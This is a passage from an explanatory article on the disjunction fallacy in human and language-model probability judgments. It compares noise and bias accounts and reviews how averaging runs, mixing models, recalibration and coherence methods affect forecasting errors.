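Nilsson, Juslin and Anders Winman replied in 2016 that a heuristic can produce the same results. This is easy to check for the sum that should be zero. Suppose that people give one of "late" and "rain" a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.20. They judge "late or rain" by giving 70% of the weight to the likelier part, and "late and rain" by giving 70% to the less likely part. Their answers are 0.62 and 0.38, which are both wrong, but 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.62 − 0.38 is exactly zero. The same holds for any other probabilities and weights, as long as the two weights match. The sum therefore can't be used to tell noisy counting from averaging the parts.

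Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori objected in the same year that the noise model does not fit newer experiments on the conjunction fallacy. Huang and colleagues add that the model implies a pull towards 50% even for impossible events. With a d of 0.25, people would on average give a 25% chance that there is a flying cat made of cheese outside their house. They also think it would be wasteful for people to recall a new set of cases for each question. If people reused the same set for A and for "A or B", the disjunction fallacy would not arise.

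Another way to test the accounts is to ask people the same questions twice. Nilsson and colleagues did this in 2009, in an experiment that Costello and Watts describe in detail. Participants judged whether countries had more than 6,230,780 inhabitants, the median for the list, and also judged conjunctions and disjunctions of such statements. When the researchers averaged each person's two answers, the disjunction fallacy became more frequent.

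This is what should happen if the mean judgments break the rule, but Costello and Watts have another explanation. The answers were in steps of ten percentage points, so ties were common. Suppose someone gives both A and "A or B" 70% the first time, but 70% and 60% the second time. Only the second pair breaks the rule, but the averages, 70% and 65%, also break it. In a simulation with equal d and answers in steps of ten, averaging two answers raised the rate of disjunction fallacies from 15% to 19%. With many more repetitions, ties would become rare and the accounts' predictions would diverge as in the table, so two answers per person are too few to show which account is right.

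### Mean judgments that break the rule

Averages over many people offer a stronger test. If people's average judgment of "A or B" is below their average judgment of A by more than chance can explain, some people's own mean judgments must break the rule too. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2009) collects such averages from earlier experiments, including a version of the Linda problem by Morier and Borgida (1984) and judgments from Fisk (2002). The last column gives the weight on the likelier part that would produce the mean judgment of "A or B" if people took a weighted average of the two parts' probabilities.

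| Events | Likelier part | Less likely part | "A or B" | Weight on the likelier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morier and Borgida: Linda is a feminist, a bank teller | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Fisk: one likely, one unlikely | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Fisk: both likely | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Fisk: both unlikely | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 59% |

In every row, the mean judgment of the disjunction is below that of its more likely part. Busemeyer and colleagues conclude that noise can't explain this, because averaging cancels noise. Their conclusion is correct for noise around a coherent mean, and for Costello and Watts's model if the error rate d is the same for disjunctions and single events. It doesn't follow if people make more mistakes with disjunctions.

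However, even an unequal d can't easily explain these results under the noise account. In the Linda problem, people would have to misread at least 35% of the cases for "feminist or bank teller", even if they misread none for "feminist". The row with two unlikely events is harder to explain. Extra mistakes move a judgment towards 50%, so they should raise the judgment of an unlikely disjunction, but the mean judgment was only 0.27 for the disjunction, compared with 0.36 for its likelier part. The Bayesian sampler has the same difficulty, because a smaller sample also moves the mean judgment towards 50%.

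The Linda judgments also fail Costello and Watts's own test. The mean for "feminist and bank teller" was 0.36, so the sum is 0.83 + 0.26 − 0.36 − 0.60 = 0.13, or 13 points on a 100-point scale, when it should be zero.

At least some of the disjunction fallacy in people is therefore bias, though how much probably depends on the question. People in Ireland have seen thousands of cloudy days and can estimate from memory how common they are, but nobody has met Linda, and her description makes it very tempting to judge by similarity. Forecasters can likewise draw on many past cases when predicting the next interest-rate decision, but on few or none when predicting an unprecedented disaster.

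Averaging the parts fits all four rows with fairly similar weights, but it is not the only systematic explanation. Busemeyer and colleagues use the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. Answering a question turns the arrow to the direction of the answer given, which can change the probabilities of the answers to the next question.

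Suppose the "feminist" and "not a bank teller" directions are each 20 degrees from the arrow, on opposite sides. Each then has a probability of 0.88. To judge "feminist or bank teller", the person works out the probability that neither is true and subtracts it from 1. Thinking first of Linda as not a bank teller turns the arrow away from "feminist", so the probability of "not a feminist" rises from 0.12 to 0.41. The probability that neither is true is 0.88 × 0.41, or about 0.36, which leaves 0.64 for the disjunction. Even without any noise, this is well below the 0.88 for "feminist" alone.

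The early quantum models did not allow a disjunction to be judged less likely than both of its parts, but people in the election study often judged it that way. Huang and colleagues therefore added a noisy process that turns the internal probability into an answer. In a comparison by Huang and Busemeyer, this combined model did better than both Costello and Watts's model and the Bayesian sampler, though it also had shortcomings.

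A good fit is still weak evidence that people reason this way. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that ordinary probability models can also produce the conjunction fallacy if answering one question affects the answer to the next, and that data on the fallacy alone do little to narrow the choice of model. Whether people follow the quantum model or average the parts makes little difference to the effect of averaging repeated judgments, because on both accounts the mean judgment itself breaks the rule.

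## Disjunction errors in language models and what averaging does to them

Language models also commit the disjunction fallacy. The most detailed comparison with people is the GPT-5 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, who asked the model the 2020 election questions in November 2025. They ran 553 sessions, one for each person in their human sample, and asked all 78 questions in each, for 43,134 answers in total.

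| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Disjunctions judged less likely than at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those errors in which the disjunction was below both parts | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Conjunctions judged more likely than at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Correlation between the two kinds of error | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Average gap between 100% and the sum of Biden's and Trump's chances in a state | 25 points | 0.004 points |

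Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's errors are structured and don't come from noise. They think the correlation of 0.97 suggests that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error. They compare it to the early quantum model, which allows a disjunction to be judged less likely than one of its parts but not both. They also concede that the correlation might be a side effect of GPT-5 making so few errors.

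### Are GPT-5's errors bias or noise?

A simpler explanation for the correlation is that a disjunction error implies an equal conjunction error when a model's answers for opposite events add up to 100%. Trump wins Missouri or Ohio unless Biden wins both. Suppose GPT-5 gives Trump 91% in Missouri but gives "Trump wins Missouri or Ohio" only 88%, a disjunction error of three points. If its answers for opposite events add up to 100%, it will give Biden 9% in Missouri but 12% for winning both states, a conjunction error of three points.

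The questionnaire included the opposite of every disjunction. A model whose answers for opposite events always added up to 100% would therefore make the two errors equally often in every session, and the correlation would be exactly 1. GPT-5's answers for opposite events in single states came very close to adding up to 100%. Its answers for the four possible results in two states also added up to 100%, to within about a tenth of a percentage point on average. Either bias or noise could produce the high correlation in such a model, so the correlation doesn't help distinguish bias from noise.

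Disjunctions were almost never rated below both of their parts, but such a result can require a large error. For example, GPT-5's average answers gave Trump about a 91% chance of winning Missouri and a 68% chance of winning Ohio. Since Trump would rarely win Ohio and lose Missouri, the right answer for "Missouri or Ohio" is barely above the answer for Missouri alone. A small error can therefore put the disjunction below Missouri, but it would have to be more than 20 points too low to fall below Ohio as well.

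GPT-5's answers varied between sessions. The published test statistics imply a standard deviation of about three points for Trump's chances in Missouri and Montana, and about five to eight points in the other four states. That is enough to cause many violations by chance when a disjunction is barely more likely than its part. But if GPT-5 just rated all of Trump's chances higher in some sessions than in others, the variation would not cause violations within a session.

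The error rates depended strongly on the choice of states. This too fits both bias and noise, because a bias can differ between questions, and noise breaks the rule more often when the right answers are close together.

The 18.7% rate is a poor guide to how often a forecasting system would make this error because of the study's design. Each session began by assigning GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of one human participant. The instructions asked for intuitive first impressions, as they had for people, whereas a forecasting system usually prompts its model to do research and reason carefully. GPT-5 could also see only its seven most recent answers. The six single-state questions came first, so it answered most of the disjunctions without seeing its answers about the individual states.

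The assigned identities probably mattered little, since age, gender and education had no clear effect on the error rates. In that respect the sessions resemble repeated runs. The researchers did not vary the length of the memory or the request for intuition, so the effects of both are unclear.

GPT-5 had presumably also learned the election result in training, though it was instructed to answer as if the result were unknown. Memory of the result doesn't seem to explain its low error rate, since the model gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won. The error rate was also low in a follow-up with 100 of the same identities, where questions about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election produced disjunction errors in only 14.7% of cases.

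It is still unknown whether averaging would remove GPT-5's errors. Imannezhad and colleagues checked the rule within each session and then averaged the results, rather than averaging the probabilities first and then checking the rule. Their data statement refers only to the human data. Averaging the probabilities first would usually reveal even a one-point violation, because with about 270 sessions for each set of states and a standard deviation of five points, the average answer to a question has a standard error of only 0.3 points.

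### Evidence from earlier models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already looked for both bias and noise in four older models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, as Costello and Watts had done with people. One of these was

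judgment of A + judgment of "B and not A" − judgment of "A or B"

Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs averaged close to zero. Sums with one more plus than minus, like this one, were too high, and those with two more were further off. People show the same pattern, which would arise if every answer were pulled towards 50%. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

That pull is a different bias from the disjunction fallacy, which is judging "A or B" less likely than A. A model that answered 50% to every question would produce the largest deviations that Zhu and Griffiths' preferred theory allows, but it would never commit the fallacy, because it would give "A or B" the same probability as A.

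Zhu and Griffiths also submitted each prompt five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their mean was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. In the Bayesian sampler, the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the samples are drawn from, so it is almost three times as high at 50% as at 90%. The result only weakly supports that theory, because answers that average close to 0% or 100% can't vary much without leaving the scale.

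Regardless of the theory, noise is most likely to make forecasts break the disjunction rule for events of middling probability, so those events need the most runs.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on forecasting questions rather than general judgments. They wrote sets of logically related questions, asked each question separately and checked the answers against ten rules. The table gives failure rates on three of these rules for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

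| Check | What the rule requires | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 18% |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than either part, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either part, and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 48% |

The 48% includes every failure of the "or" check, not only disjunction fallacies. The check has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a forecaster who gives A 5%, B 3% and "A or B" 15% fails it by judging the disjunction too likely. The upper limit may well explain why o1-mini failed this check twice as often as the "and" check. When A and B are both below 50%, only a conjunction fallacy can break the "and" rule, but an estimate can break the "or" rule by being either too high or too low.

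The consequence check is closer to the disjunction rule, since A implies "A or B". To ignore trivial differences, Paleka and colleagues counted only violations above a threshold, about ten percentage points in the middle of the scale. Noise alone can still produce violations that large. If two questions have the same mean answer and each answer has a standard deviation of eight points, 19% of pairs will be out of order by more than ten points. A failure rate of 18% to 27% therefore doesn't establish bias.

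Failing the "or" check is also a weak predictor of accuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the correlation between failures on this check and the Brier score ranged from −0.31 to 0.24, depending on the questions and the measure. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation reached 0.92.

### Newer models

Some errors in newer models involve no noise in the answer. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on two versions of a conjunction problem like the one about Linda, which asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version and wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version. Repeating the edited question would never correct this error, and no one could have predicted it from the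 original question, which Jev always answered correctly.

Changing the language seems to have a smaller effect. In *OptimismBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the conjunction rule in 5% to 15% of cases across ten languages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke it only in Japanese, in 5% of cases. Each rate comes from just ten sets of questions, so the differences between languages may be due to chance.

Asking a model for several estimates in one answer costs less than running it repeatedly. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single probability with a weighted average of five probabilities from one response. One question described a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one probability. When asked for five,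 it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

Five estimates in one response differ from five separate runs because the model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. If it misinterprets the question at the start, all five estimates can repeat the mistake. Jhang found no confirmed effect of the five-estimate format on how far the estimated probability of a conjunction exceeded that of its less likely part.

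In another comparison, Jhang asked models for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", either in four separate calls or all in one. Separate calls raised the probability of "A and B" relative to that of the less likely of A and B by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in four set-ups, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Positive and negative errors would tend to cancel over the 20 problems, so noise alone is unlikely to explain this increase. Asking separately seems to cause a small systematic shift.

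The shift does not always produce a fallacy, though. When Jhang asked about the events separately, the average estimate for the conjunction was still below that for its less likely part for Sonnet and the higher-effort setting of Gemini. His planned tests all concerned conjunctions, and he used the disjunction only as one term in the sum that should equal zero.

### A direct test

To find out what averaging does to the disjunction fallacy, researchers could ask a model for the probabilities of A, B and "A or B, or both" in separate runs, N times each. They would average the N answers to each question, compare the disjunction's average with each part's, and repeat with larger N. As in the example of the late bus, violations should become rarer as N grows if the model's mean answers obey the rule, and become certain if they break it.

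The runs need to be in separate conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use both separate and shared conversations for their coherence tests. They point out that asking related questions in one chat tests only whether the model is coherent within a single context, which is a weaker property. A system that searches the web should also do a new search for each run, so that noise shared across runs doesn't look like bias.

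The number of runs depends on the size of the violation. If each answer has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of N answers has a standard error of

s × √(2/N)

If s is eight percentage points, the standard error is 3.6 points with ten runs of each question. Reducing it to one point, so that a two-point violation is twice the standard error, takes 128 runs of each question, or 384 runs for two events and their disjunction. At the BTF-2 agent's $0.55 per run, those 384 runs would cost about $211.

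A cheaper version would use many pairs of events and run each question ten times. Researchers could find the pairs whose average forecasts break the rule in the first five runs, then check whether they break it again in the other five. Violations caused by bias would usually recur, while those caused by chance would often disappear.

If A and B are about equally likely, the higher of their two averages will tend to be too high by chance, so comparing the disjunction only with that average would exaggerate the fallacy. If B adds nothing to the probability of A, about half of all comparisons will break the rule however large N is, so researchers should report the size of the violations as well as their number.

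No published study appears to have run this test on the disjunction rule. Several studies have averaged answers before testing related rules or have separated noise from persistent incoherence in other ways.

### What averaging did in related tests

In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) averaged five answers to each question. They paired claims with more general versions, which should be more likely. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and its general version also allowed equal averages. The general version is in effect a disjunction that includes the original claim.

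Even after averaging, GPT-4o failed to give the general claim a higher probability than the specific one in 26 of 100 pairs. When prompted to think step by step, it failed in 21. Not all of these failures are fallacies, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as failures, and models that answer in round numbers often produce ties. They also gave no failure rate for single answers, so their results don't show whether averaging helped.

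Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compared different numbers of runs. They showed GPT-OSS-120B a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. In separate sessions, they asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, such as "the first or the second". They measured incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. Per dollar staked, this profit equals the largest change to any one answer in the smallest correction that makes the whole set coherent.

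The incoherence averaged 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Averaging up to five answers before checking reduced it only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. There was little noise to remove, so most of the incoherence was a stable feature of the model's answers to those prompts.

Averaging can't raise the guaranteed profit above the average for single runs, even if the mean answers break the rules. But it can increase the number of violations, as the earlier example with incoherent means showed. The guaranteed profit can therefore fall modestly while violations become more consistent.

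The measure also combines violations of different rules. In one very incoherent set, the model assigned 40.00% and 38.33% to two ranges, but 81.67% to their union. The union should have been 78.33%, so its estimate for the disjunction was too high, which is the opposite of the fallacy.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models in the study. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, had an average profit about a hundred times higher, so one model's coherence is a poor guide to another's.

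The best evidence from real forecasting questions comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, which tested GPT-5.1 with web search. One of its rules is that an event must be at least as likely as any event nested inside it. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%, so a win by at least 1% must be at least as likely. The disjunction rule is a special case, because A is nested inside "A or B". Averaging ten runs reduced the average size of nesting violations by 53%.

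This 53% reduction is large, but smaller than we would expect if noise were the only cause. If two questions have equal means and independent, bell-shaped noise, averaging ten runs shrinks the typical difference between their answers by a factor of √10, or 68%. If the means are in the right order, violations shrink even more. The smaller reduction suggests that some of GPT-5.1's mean answers were in the wrong order.

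The inference isn't certain, because averaging can shrink rare, very large errors more slowly than bell-shaped noise. But another result in the same study fits it. The probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must add up to 100%, and averaging reduced violations of this rule by only 42%. If the violations came from independent bell-shaped noise, averaging would have reduced their average size by 68%, or their average square by 90%.

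Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured noise and persistent incoherence separately in seven current models. His test uses the law of total probability, by which an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is. In one problem, a newspaper reports that a factory will not close. The newspaper is careful with probability 0.258 and careless with probability 0.742. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

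Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call and measured the gap between the direct answer for the event and the one implied by the other answers. For some problems, he asked the whole set of questions in three wordings and counted variation in the gap across wordings as noise. To estimate the part of the gap that persists across wordings, he squared the average gap for each problem, averaged these squares, subtracted the noise that would remain after averaging three wordings, and took the square root. In the table, 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%.

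| Model | Noise (log-odds) | Persistent incoherence (log-odds) | 95% interval for the persistent part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.00–0.25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.00–0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.10–0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.15–0.48 |

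GLM and Gemini look equally incoherent when asked once, with an average gap of 0.26 each, but averaging would help GLM more. If the noise is independent, averaging over ten wordings would reduce GLM's root-mean-square gap from 0.54 to 0.20 and Gemini's from 0.57 to 0.32. The intervals are wide, so the models' ranking is uncertain. The persistent errors mostly differed from problem to problem, so subtracting one fixed amount from every answer would not remove them.

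These results don't give a rate for the disjunction fallacy, but they make it unlikely that incoherence in current models is all bias or all noise. Potash's noise includes any effect of the prompt's wording, which stays the same when a forecaster repeats one prompt. To average out that effect, the forecaster would also have to vary the wording.

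## Ways to reduce the error that averaging leaves

Extra runs of one model can't correct an error that every run shares. To reduce that error, researchers have tried adding forecasts from other models, adjusting the final forecast with a formula, making related forecasts obey the rules of probability, and doing more research where runs disagree.

| Method | Error it can reduce | Error it leaves |
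|---|---|---|
| Mixing different models | Biases that differ between the models | Biases that the models share |
| Recalibration | Biases with a regular pattern, such as hedging towards 50% | Mistakes specific to one question, and the disjunction fallacy |
| Coherence methods | The disjunction fallacy and other contradictions | Forecasts that are coherent but wrong |
| More research on disagreements | Mistakes that only some runs make | Mistakes on which all runs agree |

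### Mixing different models

In the earlier example, the model's mean answer for a European Central Bank rate cut was 0.42, and the right probability was 0.30. Suppose a second model's mean answer is 0.24. The average of the two is 0.33, so the bias falls from 0.12 to 0.03. If the second model's mean answer is 0.40 instead, the average is 0.41 and the bias only falls to 0.11.

In an early test of mixing models, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) used 31 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament that ran between October 2023 and January 2024. Twelve models answered each question three times, and the median of all the answers became the forecast. These forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, close to the 0.19 of the tournament's human crowd but worse than the 0.15 that GPT-4 scored on its own.

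The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. With so few questions, chance alone could explain a gap of 12 percentage points. However, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) later found the same lean towards yes on 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were too high by an average of 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively, so the mean of the three would still be 11 points too high.

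Across the 568 questions, the three models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". This is too strong, partly because he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome makes such errors correlated even if the models have no bias in common.

The Metaculus community's score of 0.084 on the same questions gives a rough idea of how much this matters. That score includes both the outcome uncertainty and the community's own mistakes. If nearly all of it was outcome uncertainty, the shared outcomes would account for about half of the variance in the models' errors, and the correlation between the models' own mistakes would be about 0.5.

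Averaging can still reduce error at a correlation of 0.77. The three models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182. Based on these scores and the published biases and correlations, the mean of their forecasts would have scored about 0.150, better than any of the three. Some of this gain may come from memorized outcomes, because many of the events happened before the models' training ended. If one model has memorized an outcome and another hasn't, averaging helps in a way that it can't with future events.

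How accurate a second model must be to improve the average depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. If neither model has an overall bias and the correlation is 0.77, an equally weighted average beats the better model as long as the weaker model's Brier score is less than about 27% higher than the better model's. At a correlation of 0.95, the limit is only about 5%. Most of the models in the 2024 crowd scored between 0.21 and 0.25, at least 40% worse than GPT-4, which helps explain why GPT-4 did better alone.

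Some models are biased in opposite directions. *OptimismBench* asked 16 models how likely various plans were to succeed and, separately, how likely they were to fail. The two answers should total 100%, but the average total was 110% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaging the two models' answers would bring the total to about 101%. But 14 of the 16 models had totals above 100%, so two models chosen at random would be biased in the same direction about three quarters of the time. The researchers describe the excess as optimism, although overestimating the probability of whichever outcome the question asks about would produce the same totals.

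Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, studied which models to combine when a system can make only five runs per question. They used 113 Metaculus questions and five models, and scored all 101 five-run combinations with no more than three runs from any model. The best combination had two runs from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

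Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the best combination's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

These results support mixing, but they don't show that it beats repeating the best model. The limit of three runs per model ruled out a combination of five runs from one model. The calculation used the average of a model's three runs even when a combination included that model only once. This hid the main benefit of repeating a model, which is lower noise. The researchers also chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and gave no confidence intervals.

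*Two Heads Are Better Than One* tested whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. The researchers took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups. Within each group, every model had answered the same 1,000 or more questions. The researchers set aside the most accurate model in each group and combined the others in pairs, using half of the questions to fit a weight for each model and the other half to score the pair. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the model set aside.

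But the researchers identified these pairs after seeing the scores. A group of 18 models contains 136 pairs of weaker models, so luck probably contributed to their results. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% matched or beat the strongest model in their group, but only 6% did with equal weights. Combining more models hardly helped. The number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three models and fell back to 11 with four or five.

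The fitted weights didn't have to add up to 1, so they could also scale the combined forecast up or down. In a follow-up test on larger sets of questions, the weights in one successful pair were 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.14 for Mistral Large. If both models answer 60%, this combination gives about 40%. Weights like these correct a bias towards yes, which a formula could also do for a single model.

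To see whether such corrections explained the whole gain, the researchers recalibrated each weaker model separately. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Mixing therefore probably helps beyond recalibration, though the best pair had the advantage of being chosen from many more candidates.

A forecaster that isn't a language model may make different mistakes from one that is, so combining the two can reduce the error. On the 1,610 prediction-market questions described earlier, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A mix of about one third AIA Forecaster and two thirds market price scored 0.106, better than either alone. Alur and colleagues found that mixing did not help on an easier set of market questions, where the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 and the market 0.097.

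Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 the human crowd's median forecast and let it revise its own. This improved its score from 0.17 to 0.14, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate.

### Recalibration and extremizing

Recalibration changes a forecast according to a formula. One common version, Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

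The term b moves every forecast in the same direction, so a negative b can correct a lean towards yes. With b = −0.5 and a = 1, for example, a forecast of 50% becomes 38%. The factor a corrects hedging. Extremizing means using an a above 1, which moves forecasts away from 50%. With b = 0, a forecast of p becomes

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The AIA Forecaster uses a = √3, or about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022.

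| Forecast | After extremizing | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250, unchanged | 0.250, unchanged |
| 60% | 67% | 0.160 becomes 0.110 | 0.360 becomes 0.447 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.090 becomes 0.035 | 0.490 becomes 0.660 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 0.0025 becomes 0.00004 | 0.903 becomes 0.988 |

Extremizing helps only if the original forecasts were too cautious. Raising a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the average score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. If the original forecasts were well calibrated, extremizing makes them worse.

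Extremizing the mean of ten runs lowered the AIA Forecaster's Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This improvement of 0.0064 was larger than the 0.0042 gained by averaging the ten runs. The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. Extremizing barely moves forecasts near 50%, and those near 0% or 100% have little room to improve.

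Alur and colleagues give examples of the hedging that the formula corrects. In one, the model was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for small risks, such as a new record in an officially approved time trial.

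The best formula for one set of forecasts may not suit another. When the researchers fitted Platt scaling to an older collection of questions and applied it to ForecastBench, the score was 0.1104, and only slightly more than half the gain remained. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Platt scaling made GPT-5.1's forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score by 1.7%. A forecaster should therefore check that a model's forecasts are still too close to 50% before moving them away from it.

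A formula that uses only the forecast's number adjusts a mistaken forecast the same way as a cautious one. Suppose an event's right probability is 0.60 and the model's mean answer is 0.40. Extremizing turns 0.40 into 0.33, further from the right answer, and raises the excess squared error from 0.040 to 0.072. On the 89 BTF-2 questions where all eight runs were on the wrong side of 50%, extremizing the mean would make every score worse.

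Extremizing also magnifies noise. Near 50%, it multiplies small differences between forecasts by a factor of *a*, so *a* = √3 triples the variance. Averaging the forecasts before extremizing is therefore safer, because it leaves little noise to magnify.

Recalibration also cannot remove a disjunction fallacy, because any formula that turns higher forecasts into higher results keeps them in the same order. In the central bank example, the model gave the European Central Bank 0.42 and "either bank" 0.35. Extremizing turns these into 0.36 and 0.25. The first forecast is now much closer to the right probability of 0.30, but the gap between the two has grown from 7 to 11 percentage points. Similarly, Platt scaling made GPT-5.1's violations of the nesting rule 5% larger on average, and its violations of the rule that some sets of probabilities must add up to 100% grew by 28%.

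### Making related forecasts coherent

The simplest way to repair a disjunction fallacy is to replace the forecasts with the nearest pair that obeys the rule. For 0.42 and 0.35, this means giving both questions 0.385. If the original forecasts are x for A and y for "A or B", with x above y, this repair lowers the sum of the two squared errors by at least

(x − y)² / 2

This is true whatever the outcome, because "A or B" must happen if A does. Here the guaranteed improvement is 0.07²/2, or about 0.0025, in total across the two questions.

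The guarantee applies only to the sum of the squared errors. If neither bank cuts its rate, correcting the fallacy lowers the squared error for the European Central Bank from 0.176 to 0.148 but raises the one for "either bank" from 0.123 to 0.148.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether enforcing coherence makes forecasts more accurate. Their program took a question, wrote related ones, such as its negation or a paraphrase, and asked GPT-4o mini about each. It then replaced the answers with a coherent set, and in some versions repeated this up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the rules the program enforced, but did not become reliably more accurate or more coherent on other rules.

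This is only modest evidence against coherence methods, because the researchers tried a few rules on one small model and did not include the disjunction rule. But it fits the arithmetic, which guarantees only small gains, and the researchers' point that someone who answers 50% to everything would pass the tests for negation and paraphrase.

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. When Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by coherence and by accuracy, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But stronger models are probably better at both, so this doesn't show that repairing a model's contradictions would improve its forecasts.

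*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions about the opposite outcome, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of nested events. GPT-5.1 researched and forecast each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revised the forecasts together. The researchers had trained it on earlier questions with known outcomes, rewarding both accuracy and coherence.

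The table compares this method with the alternatives on 1,587 later questions. All changes are relative to a single run of GPT-5.1.

| Method | Brier score | Nesting violations | Violations of totals that must be 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −53% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Revision by a language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
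| Revision by the trained model | −9.3% | −83% | −86% |

Removing every contradiction improved accuracy less than averaging ten runs did. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. When the researchers gave the trained model only the questions and forecasts, without the reasoning, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from using the nearest coherent forecasts. Most of the benefit therefore came from the evidence and arguments in the reasoning. The contradictions may have helped the model see where to use that reasoning.

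### Computing a disjunction from its parts

Another approach is to ask the AI only for the probability of each part of a disjunction, then calculate the probability of the whole. Suppose a company could fail in three independent ways, each with a probability of 20%. The chance that it avoids all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of failure is about 49%. The result can never be lower than the probability of any part, so the disjunction fallacy is impossible.

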